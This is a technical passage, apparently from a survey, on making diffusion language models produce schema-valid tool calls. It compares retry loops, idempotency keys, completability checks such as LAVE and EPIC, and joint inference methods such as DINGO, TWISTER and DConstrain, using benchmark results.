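When most calls are valid, retries add little time on average. DiffusionGemma fixed about eight tokens per pass in Cao and colleagues' test, so a 30-token refund call takes about four passes, or 0.05 seconds, versus 0.15 seconds for the autoregressive Gemma 4. A third try would eliminate that advantage, but at 89.5% validity with independent tries, only about 1% of requests need one. Retries add more time if each one also repeats a long stretch of reasoning.

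Retries are more common when a response contains several calls. If each of four calls is independently valid 89.5% of the time, all four are valid only 64% of the time. After three tries at the whole response, 4.6% of batches still have an invalid call. If the loop keeps the valid calls and retries only the others, with three tries for each call, the failure rate falls to about 0.5%. A diffusion model is well suited to retrying this way because it can hold the valid calls fixed and refill the rest.

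The application should validate every call in a response before it runs any of them. For example, a response might contain a valid cancellation and an invalid refund. If the application cancels the order and then regenerates the response to fix the refund, the new response will probably contain the cancellation again. If the retries run out, the order is cancelled but the customer has no refund.

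### Why resampling must stop before the tool runs

A failed try has no effect outside the program until the gate releases a call. Once the tool has received the call, the action may have succeeded even if the program gets an error. For example, a refund service may pay the customer and then time out before it replies. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that retried after such failures without checking often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking the state of the outside system before retrying significantly reduced duplicates in every setting tested.

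Another safeguard is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and avoid acting twice. Models don't always reuse the right key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

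*ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, blocks duplicates by storing each result under the tool's name and arguments and returning the stored result if the same call is repeated. Resampling can defeat this check. If the first refund call gives the reason as "Arrived broken" and the new sample gives it as "Item was broken", the arguments differ and the customer gets two refunds. The application should therefore create the idempotency key itself, before the model's first try, and attach the same key to whichever call passes the gate. If the tool then times out, the application can resend that exact call with the same key, without sampling a new one.

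## Checking during generation that the call can still be completed

A retry loop discovers a malformed call only after the model has finished it. A sampler can step in earlier by testing each proposed token and refusing any that would make a valid call impossible. Autoregressive grammar engines do this with a mask. For diffusion models, the usual test is whether the draft is still completable, meaning that some way of filling its open positions gives a valid call. If $F(x)$ is the set of strings that can result from filling the blanks in a draft $x$, and $V$ is again the set of valid calls, the draft is completable when

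$$F(x)\cap V\neq\varnothing.$$

A fully blank draft passes the check if some valid call fits into it, and a draft with no blanks passes only if it is a valid call. A sampler that starts from a fully blank draft and accepts only updates that pass will therefore produce a valid call if it fills every blank.

### Why holes make a draft hard to judge

An autoregressive grammar engine only has to judge prefixes such as `{"order_id":48213,`. A diffusion model's draft of the same refund call can have holes in it:

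```
{"order_id":  ▢  ,"currency":"  ▢  ","reason":"  ▢  ▢  "}
```

This draft can be completed correctly with `48213`, `EUR`, `Arrived` and `broken`. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{20}$ ways to fill four blanks, so the sampler can't try them all. Text to the right of a blank can also be ambiguous. A lone quotation mark between two blanks may open a string or close one, and the digits `213` may be a whole number or the end of `48213`. A checker has to consider every reading until the model fills the blanks.

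### The intersection test

In *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) treat this as a question of whether two sets of strings overlap. The first set, $L$, contains every valid call. A context-free grammar describes it, using rules that can nest structures to any depth, as JSON does with objects. The second set, $C_x$, contains everything the draft might become if text of any length can fill each hole. The method joins neighbouring tokens into chunks, and $C_x$ consists of all strings that start with the first chunk, end with the last, and contain the others in order. This is a regular language, which means a finite automaton can recognise it using only a fixed number of states and no other memory.

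The draft can be completed exactly when $L\cap C_x$ is not empty. Since $L$ is context-free and $C_x$ is regular, their intersection is also context-free, and a standard procedure can decide whether a context-free grammar produces any string.

For a small example, suppose a call contains nothing but a currency, and the grammar has two main rules:

```
Call → Open Rest
Rest → Pair Close
```

`Open` stands for an opening brace, `Close` for a closing brace, and `Pair` for either `"currency":"EUR"` or `"currency":"USD"`. The draft so far is `{ □ }`, where □ is a hole. The draft's automaton starts in state 0, moves to state 1 after the opening brace, and is in the accepting state, 2, whenever the last symbol was a closing brace.

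The model now proposes a second closing brace inside the hole, which would turn the draft into `{ □ } □ }`. The new automaton moves to state 2 at the first closing brace, and reaches its accepting state, 3, only when a later closing brace comes last. For each grammar symbol, the test works out between which states its text can move the automaton:

| Symbol | Moves in `{ □ }` | Moves in `{ □ } □ }` |
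|---|---|---|
| `Open` | 0→1, 1→1, 2→1 | 0→1, 1→1, 2→2, 3→2 |
| `Pair` | 1→1, 2→1 | 1→1, 2→2, 3→2 |
| `Close` | 1→2, 2→2 | 1→2, 2→3, 3→3 |
| `Rest` (`Pair`, then `Close`) | 1→2, 2→2 | 1→2, 2→3, 3→3 |
| `Call` (`Open`, then `Rest`) | 0→2, 1→2, 2→2 | 0→2, 1→2, 2→3, 3→3 |

In the original draft, a `Call` can move the automaton from state 0 to the accepting state 2, so a valid completion exists. With the proposed extra brace, a `Call` would have to lead from state 0 to state 3, and none does. The sampler therefore rejects the brace, sets its probability to zero and draws another proposal.

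For a grammar with $|P|$ rules and $|\Sigma|$ basic symbols, and an automaton with $|Q|$ states, the grammar of the intersection can have as many as

$$O(|P||Q|^3+|P||Q|^2|\Sigma|)$$

rules. Doubling the number of states can therefore make it eight times as large, and the sampler needs a new test for every proposal. Mündler and colleagues avoid building most of this grammar. Their search works upwards from single symbols, as in the table, and stops as soon as it finds a way to produce a complete call.

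They tested the method on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 32 steps for 256 positions, or eight tokens per step. The sampler gave up after 100 rejected proposals. In a second version, the software then finished the output itself with a filler completion, a valid ending that it read off the successful test. Averaged over the four models, the share of valid outputs was:

| Task | No constraint | Intersection test | Test with filler completion |
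|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction (272 tasks) | 59.5% | 74.2% | 100% |
| C++ programs (164 tasks) | 26.0% | 42.1% | 99.5% |

The median run took 30% longer than without constraints. Some runs were up to 19% faster, but only because the sampler stopped before finishing. The test on its own left about a quarter of the JSON outputs invalid or unfinished, so the perfect score in the last column depends heavily on the filler.

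### LAVE: filling the holes with the model's own predictions

One weakness of the intersection test is that it allows text of any length in a hole, while a diffusion model has a fixed number of blanks. Consider this draft:

```
{"order_id":  48213  ▢  "reason":"  Arrived  broken  "}
```

The blank would have to hold the whole currency field and its commas. The test accepts the draft because some text could validly fill the blank, but no single token contains that text, so the sampler can only keep proposing tokens until its budget runs out. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a C++ program that got stuck this way, with one blank left when it still needed a variable name, a closing parenthesis and a semicolon.

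LAVE, a method from February 2026, uses the fact that a diffusion model predicts every blank in each pass. When the model proposes a token, LAVE takes the text up to the rightmost token written so far and fills its blanks in ten different ways by sampling from those predictions. It accepts the token if an ordinary parser finds that at least one of the ten results could be the beginning of a valid call.

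A successful filling fits the actual number of blanks and proves that the draft can still lead to a valid call. If ten fillings fail, an eleventh might still have worked. To measure how often this matters, Zhang and colleagues blanked about a fifth of the tokens in the opening parts of correct C++ programs. Ten fillings included a valid one in 98.1% of cases with Dream-7B and 97.3% with LLaDA-8B. In the remaining cases, LAVE would have rejected a good token.

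False rejections should become more common when many interdependent positions are open, because LAVE draws each token in a filling separately. If one filling is valid with probability $a$, ten independent fillings all fail with probability $(1-a)^{10}$. In the earlier example of the closing quotation mark and brace, separate draws gave a valid ending 52% of the time, so ten fillings would almost never all fail. With five such pairs open, $a$ falls to about 4%, and all ten fillings fail 68% of the time.

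After five rejections in a row, LAVE replaces the draft's beginning with the last filled version that passed the parser. If that version is identical to the current text, LAVE adds one more token from those the grammar allows next. Sampling then resumes. On JSON, this recovery step raised validity from 95.8% to 99.5% for LLaDA-8B and from 94.8% to 99.0% for Dream-7B.

The main experiments used 128 steps for 256 positions, or two tokens per step. The table shows the percentage of valid outputs on the same JSON and C++ tasks that Mündler and colleagues used:

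| Model | JSON: no constraint | JSON: intersection test | JSON: LAVE | C++: no constraint | C++: intersection test | C++: LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 85.4 | 94.8 | 99.5 | 74.2 | 86.1 | 90.9 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 | 89.5 | 91.3 |
| Dream-7B | 86.8 | 94.9 | 99.0 | 76.2 | 87.6 | 96.0 |
| DiffuCoder | 89.9 | 92.1 | 99.6 | 79.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |

Every output that was still invalid under LAVE had reached the length limit because the model kept repeating something, such as spaces or line breaks. Each extra space passes the check, even though the call never gets finished.

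LAVE helps most when the sampler fixes many tokens per step. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of steps for Dream-7B on JSON. Dividing the time per output by the share of valid outputs gives the average time needed for one valid output, if failed attempts are simply repeated and each try is independent:

| Steps | Valid, no constraint | Valid, LAVE | Seconds per valid output, no constraint | Seconds per valid output, LAVE |
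|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.8% | 76.3% | 25.4 | 4.2 |
| 32 | 21.0% | 91.7% | 13.9 | 4.1 |
| 64 | 63.6% | 97.2% | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 128 | 86.8% | 99.0% | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| 256 | 97.4% | 100% | 16.3 | 16.0 |

At 32 steps, LAVE is more than three times as fast as plain retries, while at 128 steps their speeds are almost the same. But using fewer steps makes the content worse. With LAVE, 54.4% of outputs matched the reference answer at 128 steps, compared with only 32.2% at 32 steps.

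### EPIC: testing several tokens at once

The intersection test also slows down parallel generation. When the model proposes eight tokens in one step, the sampler has to test them one at a time, because accepting one may rule out the next. If it tested all eight together and the test failed, the result wouldn't show which tokens conflicted, and the conflict could be in any of 247 groups of two or more tokens.

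*EPIC* (Jin and Han, late May 2026) first searches for a compatible group with a test that takes less compute. It turns the grammar into a finite automaton that accepts every valid call but also some invalid ones, such as a nested object missing a closing brace. If the automaton rejects a group, no valid call can contain all of its tokens, so EPIC splits the group by confidence and tries smaller ones.

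EPIC then runs an exact test on each group that passes, using an Earley-style parser, which combines the grammar's predictions about what should come next with evidence from the text. EPIC runs the parser directly on all possible readings of the draft, which avoids converting them into a simpler automaton for every test. It also stores its analysis of unchanged stretches of text. The sampler tests any leftover tokens individually.

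Every group must pass the exact test before it enters the draft, so the shortcut doesn't weaken the check. On JSON with 32 steps, EPIC wrote an average of 2.7 to 7.0 tokens at once, depending on the model.

Jin and Han compared running times across four models and five step counts. On JSON, the original intersection test took 119.7% of the time of unconstrained generation on average, and EPIC took 95.6%. EPIC could be faster than unconstrained generation because it stopped once it had a complete valid output, while the unconstrained sampler always ran every step. The largest improvement was on C++ with Dream-Coder at 16 steps, where the relative time fell from 388.6% to 127.3%. EPIC produced about the same share of valid outputs as the original test. It still treats holes as having any length, and Jin and Han say it can't guarantee valid output when tokens and time are limited.

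### What the checks guarantee

With LAVE, every accepted update leaves a draft that can still be completed into a valid call. The same is true of the intersection test and EPIC if holes may have any length. None of the three methods guarantees that the model will find a valid completion within its budget. A token passes if one valid completion remains, even if the model gives it almost no probability, and the sampler may then have to reject many of the model's preferred tokens.

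The guarantee also depends on written tokens staying in place, as they do in LLaDA-8B. Turning a token back into a blank is safe, because the old token can still fill it. Overwriting a token can break the guarantee, so a model that can change `EUR` to `GBP` late in the process, as LLaDA2.2 and DiffusionGemma can, needs a new check for every change.

Checking every change can also prevent useful revisions. In the earlier example of a refund call without its opening brace, a model that can only overwrite tokens needs nine replacements, and the draft remains broken until it has made them all. A sampler that accepts only completable drafts would block this repair if the tokens changed one at a time, though it should already have rejected the misplaced first token.

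### Completion rates with current models

In October 2026, Cao and colleagues ran LAVE and EPIC with DiffusionGemma and LLaDA2.2 on 2,495 BFCL cases. These are the results when a call may list its fields in any order:

| Model | Method | Schema prepared | Call completed | Call valid | Time per token (no constraint = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | LAVE | 97.1% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 17.7 |
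| DiffusionGemma | EPIC | 92.4% | 88.7% | 88.2% | 26.7 |
| LLaDA2.2 | LAVE | 97.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 2.3 |
| LLaDA2.2 | EPIC | 86.4% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 19.7 |

Most of the missing calls failed before the model wrote anything, because the software couldn't prepare their schemas. LAVE lost 73 calls this way with each model, and only another 14 during generation with DiffusionGemma and 2 with LLaDA2.2. With a fixed field order, preparation almost always succeeded, but more proposals broke the stricter grammar. LAVE then failed to complete 223 of DiffusionGemma's calls, and EPIC failed to complete 471.

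Cao and colleagues reimplemented LAVE and EPIC and adapted them to models and servers they weren't designed for. Cao and colleagues were also comparing them with their own decoder, so these figures may understate what the two methods could achieve with more tuning.

Part of the slowdown arises because LAVE adds about the same delay to each pass in both tests, but the passes in the newer test are much faster. In Zhang and colleagues' JSON test, which ran on slow research software, LAVE added about 9 milliseconds to each 67-millisecond pass of Dream-7B. In the newer test, which ran on a fast server, an unconstrained pass of LLaDA2.2 takes roughly 10 milliseconds, judging by the reported speeds, and LAVE nearly doubles that by adding 8 or 9.

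On DiffusionGemma, however, LAVE increases the time per pass from about 0.05 seconds to 0.8. The main reason is probably that DiffusionGemma's canvas has 256 positions, eight times as many as an LLaDA2.2 block, so a draft can contain far more unsettled text. At the measured speeds, a 30-token refund call with LAVE takes about 0.1 seconds on LLaDA2.2 and more than 3 seconds on DiffusionGemma.

### When the budget runs out

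If a sampler reaches its rejection limit, it can return an error and send nothing to the tool. The application can then retry or ask the customer for help.

Mündler and colleagues' method, which EPIC adopts, can instead finish the call with a filler completion. The last successful test has shown that a valid ending exists, so the software can insert one without running the model again. In the refund call, the grammar accepts any integer as the order number and either of the two currencies. If the budget runs out while those fields are blank, the software might fill in the number of someone else's order, and the call would still pass every schema check.

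Jin and Han's results show how rarely the filler produces the right answer. These are EPIC's figures for the 272 JSON tasks at 128 steps:

| Model | Valid before filler | Valid after filler | Correct before filler | Correct after filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 96.3% | 100% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Dream-Coder | 94.1% | 100% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| LLaDA-8B | 96.3% | 100% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| DiffuCoder | 79.0% | 100% | 43.4% | 43.8% |

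Across the four models, the filler made about 93 invalid outputs valid, but only about one of them matched the reference answer. It did better in the extreme case of Dream-7B at 16 steps, where half the outputs needed the filler and roughly one in nine of those was correct. For a tool that moves money, making eight wrong calls for every correct one is still much worse than returning an error message.

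LAVE's recovery is less risky because it uses text sampled from the model's own predictions, and the model then continues generating. But it can still commit several tokens that were sampled separately and that the sampler would not otherwise have produced together.

### The three methods as gates

The intersection test and EPIC can bound what reaches the tool if the grammar matches the schema exactly, the check covers every change to the text, and an unfinished call leads to an error. Completing an unfinished call with filler keeps the bound, but some arguments may then come from the software instead of the model. LAVE needs an explicit check at the end because it only establishes that the text so far could begin a valid call.

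In practice, all three methods need a separate validator to check the completed calls. In Cao and colleagues' test where fields could appear in any order, 13 of DiffusionGemma's completed calls broke their schemas, 12 with EPIC and one with LAVE.

Once that validator is in place, checking during generation mainly affects how often a valid call arrives and how long it takes. For simple schemas and current models, it may not be worth the extra time. Without any constraint, about 95% of LLaDA2.2's calls were valid, and a single retry would raise that to 99.7% if the two tries were independent. LAVE completed 97.0% and took more than twice as long per token. LAVE is easier to justify when most first drafts fail, as with Dream-7B at 32 steps, where it raised validity from 21.0% to 91.7%.

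## Choosing all tokens jointly under the schema

Joint inference chooses the tokens for all open positions together from the combinations the schema allows, weighting each combination by the model's probabilities. Checking that a draft can still be completed shows that a valid call exists, but not how probable that call is under the model. In joint inference, every candidate is a complete valid call, so the sampler has no conflicting proposals to reject.

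### Turning the schema into weighted paths

The decoder first compiles the schema into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which token leads from one state to the next. In the refund call, the text `"currency":"` leads to a state where only `USD` or `EUR` can follow. Each path from the start state to an accepting state spells a valid call. If a call is shorter than the space available, padding fills the remaining positions.

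At each denoising step, the model supplies a probability $p_i(v)$ for every token $v$ at every position $i$. The decoder gives a path the product of its tokens' probabilities as a weight, then divides by the total weight of all valid paths:

$$p(x\mid x_t,V)=\frac{\mathbf{1}[x\in V]\prod_{i=1}^{L}p_i(x_i)}{\sum_{y\in V}\prod_{i=1}^{L}p_i(y_i)}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the current draft, $L$ is its length, and $V$ is the set of valid calls that fit into it. A token the sampler has already fixed counts as having probability 1 at its position.

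The sum in the denominator covers far too many calls to list, but many paths run through the same states. The decoder can therefore work from right to left and compute, for each position $i$ and state $s$, the total weight $\beta_i(s)$ of all valid ways to finish from there. If $\delta(s,v)$ is the state that token $v$ leads to from $s$, then

$$\beta_{i-1}(s)=\sum_v p_i(v)\,\beta_i(\delta(s,v)),$$

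with $\beta_L(s)$ equal to 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others. This is the backward pass. In the forward pass, the decoder goes from left to right and draws each token with probability

$$\Pr(x_i=v\mid s)=\frac{p_i(v)\,\beta_i(\delta(s,v))}{\beta_{i-1}(s)}.$$

### Two letters by hand

The earlier grammar that accepts only "aa" and "bb" is small enough to work through. With "a" at 0.9 and "b" at 0.1 in both positions, the backward pass produces these weights:

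| Text so far | Weight of the valid endings | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| `aa` or `bb` | 1 | already complete |
| `a` | 0.9 | only "a" can follow |
| `b` | 0.1 | only "b" can follow |
| nothing | 0.82 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 |

The forward pass then draws "a" first with probability $0.9\times0.9/0.82$, or 98.78%. The second letter has to match, so the output is "aa" 98.78% of the time and "bb" the other 1.22%.

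Committing to one token at a time gives "aa" only 90% of the time, because the first draw doesn't account for "a" having a much more probable ending than "b".

### The best path or a random one

*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) chooses the single most probable path. It works like the calculation above, but keeps the largest weight at each state instead of the sum. On symbolic mathematics and JSON tasks, it scored up to 68 percentage points higher than unconstrained generation. The method doesn't provide fidelity as defined earlier, although the paper calls it distribution-preserving. In the two-letter example, it always returns "aa", but "bb" should appear about once in 82 outputs.

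Dang and Ermon draw a path at random according to its weight, and can also take the best path. For a single denoising step, the draws follow the formula exactly if the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each call has only one path through it. If some calls have several paths, the sampler counts them once for each path and produces them too often.

Exactness here refers to the factorised prediction, which has already lost some information. In the earlier example of the closing quote and brace, joint sampling therefore has the same distortion as a retry loop and produces the ending without extra punctuation 31% of the time instead of 40%. Taking the best path is worse here because it never produces that ending, even though the network had learned that it was the most likely.

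### When validity follows from the method

After drawing a complete valid call, the sampler keeps some of its tokens and turns the rest back into blanks. The draft can still be completed because the removed tokens are one valid way to fill those blanks. The next step can always draw the same call again or a different valid one, and the last step fills every remaining blank from a single valid path. This holds regardless of the model's quality, so joint inference, unlike remasking alone, can bound what reaches the tool.

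The guarantee depends on the automaton matching the schema. In *Twist, Don't Tilt*, Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026) ran several automaton-based decoders on 94 JSON schemas with six diffusion models. Every output was valid JSON, but only 98% or 99% matched the schema, so one or two outputs failed in each run. The paper doesn't explain the failures. Since DINGO's method and the sampling methods had nearly identical rates, the most likely cause is something they shared, such as the conversion from schema to automaton. A finite automaton also can't represent objects nested to unlimited depth, so the compiler has to set a limit.

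When a call spans several blocks, the decoder has to let a block end before the call is finished, but only in a state from which later blocks can complete the call. For example, the first block may end in the middle of the refund's `reason`, as long as later blocks can close the string and the object.

The call must also fit in the available tokens. If the whole call has to fit into the open positions, joint inference counts them exactly, so it gives no weight to a draft with one blank where several tokens are missing. A check that assumes a blank can hold text of any length can accept such a draft and then get stuck. Across blocks, however, a state can be completable in principle but need more tokens than remain in the budget. For example, a long `reason` could use up the remaining tokens and leave the call cut off.

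Finally, no step other than the joint choice may change the tokens. A setting that discards unlikely tokens before the calculation might remove the last valid path, and the decoder must then return an error. Models that overwrite tokens, such as DiffusionGemma, also need the finished canvas to come from one valid path. These conditions involve enough software that it is still worth validating each call before it reaches the tool.

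### What Dang and Ermon gained

Dang and Ermon tested their method on BFCL's 1,351 live single-turn cases, with the two models and two output formats described earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct calls. Joint inference made every call match its automaton, so the remaining errors came from wrong content.

| Model and format | Greedy, no constraint | Greedy, joint | Sampled, no constraint | Sampled, joint |
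|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, JSON | 63.9 | 71.5 | 22.3 | 69.0 |
| Dream-7B, Python-style | 22.4 | 69.7 | 2.8 | 67.8 |
| LLaDA-8B, JSON | 59.6 | 65.6 | 56.6 | 63.3 |
| LLaDA-8B, Python-style | 50.3 | 64.0 | 46.8 | 63.0 |

Dream-7B gained most where its unconstrained output was most poorly formatted. With joint inference, its Python-style score is close to the autoregressive Llama-3.1-8B's 70.8% on the official leaderboard, but well below Qwen3-8B's 80.1%. Both diffusion models also lost much less accuracy with joint inference than without it when Dang and Ermon reduced the denoising steps from 256 to 16.

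Part of the gain comes from choosing which tokens to keep after each draw. A sampler normally keeps the tokens with the highest probability in the model's separate predictions. Dang and Ermon recalculate that probability across the valid calls only, which in the two-letter example raises confidence in the first "a" from 0.90 to 0.988. For Dream-7B's Python-style calls with greedy decoding, joint inference reached 61.5% accuracy with the original confidence scores and 69.7% with the recalculated ones. For JSON, accuracy rose less, from 69.4% to 71.5%.

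The basic procedure visits all positions in sequence, which uses a graphics processor inefficiently. On 200 BFCL cases, this procedure raised the time per output from 24.3 seconds without constraints to 51.9 seconds. A faster version first draws the automaton's state at the midpoint of the text. The two halves are then independent, so the decoder can split each of them again in parallel, and 256 positions need eight rounds instead of 256. This version took 25.4 seconds per output, 4% more than without constraints.

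That percentage depends on how slow the unconstrained model was. If the test used the paper's usual 128 steps, the method added about 8.5 milliseconds per step, almost as long as a whole pass of LLaDA2.2 on a fast server. The parallel version also does more arithmetic, which grows with the cube of the number of states instead of the square. Cao and colleagues tried the same parallel approach for finding the best path. It cut the time from 39.8 to 7.1 milliseconds on a small automaton, but on a large one the time rose from 425 to 880 milliseconds and the computation used almost 13 gigabytes of memory.

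### Why exact steps don't make an exact run

The natural standard for a whole run is the distribution a retry loop would produce, which is the model's ordinary output with the invalid calls removed. Drawing exactly at every denoising step doesn't produce this distribution. After the sampler keeps some tokens, the model makes new predictions for the others, so the weights the sampler used for its earlier choice are out of date.

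Thimmaiah and colleagues give a three-letter example in which every "a" must come before every "b" and the last letter is already "b". The sampler fixes the middle letter, then the first letter. Initially, the model gives "a" and "b" a probability of one half each at both open positions.

If the middle letter is "a", the first must also be "a", which has probability 0.5. If the middle letter is "b", either letter can come first, so a valid completion is certain. The decoder therefore chooses "a" for the middle with probability $0.5/(0.5+1)$, or one third.

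Suppose that with "a" in the middle, the model now gives "a" a probability of 0.9 at the first position. In ordinary runs, the middle letter would be "a" half the time, and 90% of those runs would be valid, as would all the runs with "b" in the middle. Among the valid runs, "a" should therefore appear in the middle with probability $0.9/(0.9+1)$, or 47%. But the decoder has already chosen it only a third of the time, and the next step can't correct that.

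Their method, TWISTER, runs several drafts in parallel, called particles, and gives each a weight. Whenever a particle has kept new tokens and the model has made new predictions, TWISTER multiplies its weight by

$$\frac{\text{probability of a valid ending under the new predictions}}{\text{probability of a valid ending under the old predictions}}.$$

In the example, the ratio is $0.9/0.5=1.8$ for particles with "a" in the middle and 1 for those with "b". Of 900 particles, about 300 would hold "a" and 600 would hold "b". After weighting, the total weight is 540 for "a" and 600 for "b", which gives "a" the correct 47%. If a few particles accumulate most of the weight, TWISTER copies them and drops the lighter ones to avoid wasting computation on drafts that barely affect the result.

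The correction compares weights across particles, so it relies on having many of them, and a single particle gets no correction. With the instruction-following version of Dream-7B, the average time per output rose from 21 seconds with the basic sampling method to 42 seconds with four particles, although the researchers hadn't optimised their code for speed.

The case for using TWISTER for tool calls is fairly weak so far. Thimmaiah and colleagues measured the bias on artificial letter patterns, and their JSON test checked validity but not whether the content was right. Where valid calls are common, a retry loop already produces the target distribution with few retries. TWISTER is more relevant when valid outputs are too rare for retries to be practical.

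### When one field depends on another

An automaton reads from left to right, so its state must record anything that a later position depends on. Suppose a call lists ten choices, each from the same four options, and must then repeat them in the same order. By the end of the first list, the automaton needs a different state for each of the $4^{10}$ possible lists, which is more than a million states.

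*Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (Su and Zhang, 2026) connects related positions in a factor graph, which represents rules as tables over only the positions they concern. The copying rule needs ten tables of 16 entries each. The decoder combines these tables with the model's predictions to find or sample a complete valid sequence, just as it does with an automaton. The computation required depends on how many positions the decoder has to consider at the same time, called the width. An automaton is a chain-shaped factor graph, so the same calculation can enforce both a schema and relations between fields.

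This extends the guarantee to relations that standard JSON Schema can't express. In one test, the models wrote JSON records that declared two or three users and an action referring to them. When only the schema was enforced, using an automaton, 64% to 73% of the records contained a broken reference. Every record was valid once the relations were enforced too. In tasks built from BFCL, the decoder chose each call from a supplied list that included the right one. When Su and Zhang enforced only the format, 1.6% of workflows executed correctly with one model and 0.8% with the other. Adding the relations raised this to 16.1%.

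The extra time ranged from 0.41% to 6.86% across the tasks tested. If a graph is too wide, the compiler rejects it before generation starts, which preserves the bound but leaves the request unserved. In a chess puzzle, for example, it rejected 110 of 1,483 boards. Free text is also limited to three tokens, so a refund's `reason` would often be too long.

Su and Zhang also measured how far finished outputs drift from the distribution at the first step. On an arithmetic puzzle, the distance was 0.54 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 to 0.22 from sampling noise alone. The distance doesn't directly measure the bias that TWISTER corrects, because the model should change its predictions as it learns the other tokens.

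Some rules still take a lot of computation with direct links. A rule that several values must all differ needs one table over all of them, and an automaton for it needs a state for each possible set of values used so far. JSON field names cause much the same problem, because an object may list its fields in any order but shouldn't contain the same one twice.

### The cost of allowing any field order

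The refund call has three required fields, which can appear in any order. An automaton that tracks which fields are still missing has to distinguish $2^3=8$ possible sets of fields already written. Cao and colleagues prove that for $k$ required fields in any order, every deterministic automaton needs at least $2^k$ states, so twenty fields would require more than a million. The size of a context-free grammar also grows exponentially with $k$.

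Earlier automaton-based decoders avoid this growth by fixing the order, usually to the one in the schema. The output is still valid, but the decoder gives zero weight to a call such as this one, which the schema allows:

```json
{"currency":"EUR","order_id":48213,"reason":"Arrived broken"}
```

A fixed order therefore preserves the bound but loses fidelity. Compilation also remains slow. In Cao and colleagues' tests with LLaDA2.2's vocabulary, DINGO's original compiler took a median of 54 seconds per BFCL schema with a fixed order and exceeded a three-minute limit on almost one schema in ten. The optimised version failed on many schemas when fields could come in any order, but with a fixed order it compiled every schema, taking a median of 2.2 seconds.

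### Keeping the field history outside the automaton

DConstrain, the decoder that Cao and colleagues built, stores the grammar rules once and keeps the list of written fields as a separate value at run time. Each field needs one bit, which is 1 if the field has appeared. For the refund call, it works like this:

| Text so far | `order_id`, `currency`, `reason` | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| `{` | 0 0 0 | any of the three fields |
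| `{"currency":"EUR"` | 0 1 0 | a comma, then `order_id` or `reason` |
| `{"currency":"EUR","reason":"Arrived broken"` | 0 1 1 | a comma, then `order_id` |
| `{"currency":"EUR","reason":"Arrived broken","order_id":48213` | 1 1 1 | more digits or the closing brace |

The rule for writing a field is the same in every row. It checks that the field's bit is 0, then sets it to 1. The rule for closing the object checks that the bits of all required fields are 1. Compilation therefore doesn't have to list the possible histories.

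DConstrain treats nested objects the same way, but keeps a separate record of which objects are still open. A single token may contain two closing braces, `}}`, and the second is allowed only if the outer object has all its required fields. For such a token, the compiler stores a short program that closes the inner object, returns to the outer one and checks its fields. At run time, DConstrain runs the program with the actual record of open objects and written fields.

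Joint inference still has to follow many possible calls at once, each with its own history. DConstrain builds only the histories that the current block or canvas can reach. It does this on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, because working out which tokens may follow doesn't require their probabilities. It also groups tokens that have the same effect on the grammar, such as most ordinary words inside a string, and later picks an individual token from the chosen group. Cao and colleagues prove that this grouping changes neither the best path nor the sampling probabilities. Without grouping, the joint calculation took almost seven times as long.

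BFCL schemas compiled in a median of 0.66 seconds for LLaDA2.2 and 0.41 for DiffusionGemma, and a server can reuse the compiled schemas for later requests. The method doesn't entirely remove the exponential worst case, because with enough unresolved tokens, the number of histories a canvas can reach may still grow very quickly.

### What the field order does to accuracy

Cao and colleagues ran DConstrain on the same 2,495 BFCL cases as their unconstrained test. Every call matched its schema, but the share of correct calls depended heavily on the field order:

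| Model | Field order | Correct, no constraint | Correct, DConstrain | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | fixed | 76.4% | 37.3% | 26.6% |
| DiffusionGemma | any | 76.6% | 81.6% | 61.7% |
| LLaDA2.2 | fixed | 80.8% | 72.7% | 71.8% |
| LLaDA2.2 | any | 80.7% | 81.6% | 90.4% |

With a fixed order, DConstrain raised DiffusionGemma's schema validity from 89.5% to 100% but cut its accuracy by more than half. A developer who measured only validity would have seen a clear improvement.

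The fixed order seems to be the cause, rather than a fault in DConstrain. With the same order, LAVE, EPIC and the optimised version of DINGO all left DiffusionGemma at about 37%, although they choose tokens in different ways. LAVE reached 79.2% when any order was allowed.

The extra time per token overstates how much longer a user waits, at least for LLaDA2.2, because that model's figure excludes the time for reading the prompt. With a fixed order, the average request took 115 milliseconds instead of 85 for LLaDA2.2, and 2.5 seconds instead of 1.9 for DiffusionGemma.

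Even so, as with LAVE, getting valid calls from LLaDA2.2 on simple schemas takes less compute with retries, because so few of its unconstrained calls fail. Cao and colleagues switched off insertion and deletion in this test, so LLaDA2.2 might do slightly better still with its full set of edits. DiffusionGemma has more to gain from choosing tokens jointly, since its accuracy with free field order rose by five points.

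Joint inference is more useful for difficult schemas. In the JSONSchemaBench test where 55.3% of DiffusionGemma's unconstrained outputs were valid, DConstrain made every output valid with a fixed field order, but raised the average time from 1.9 to 5.4 seconds. If retries were independent, allowing up to three tries would take about 3.1 seconds on average and still leave 9% of requests without a valid output, and real retries would probably do worse. DConstrain can't help with schemas it fails to compile, most of which use features its compiler doesn't support.

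### Why Dang and Ermon still gained with a fixed order

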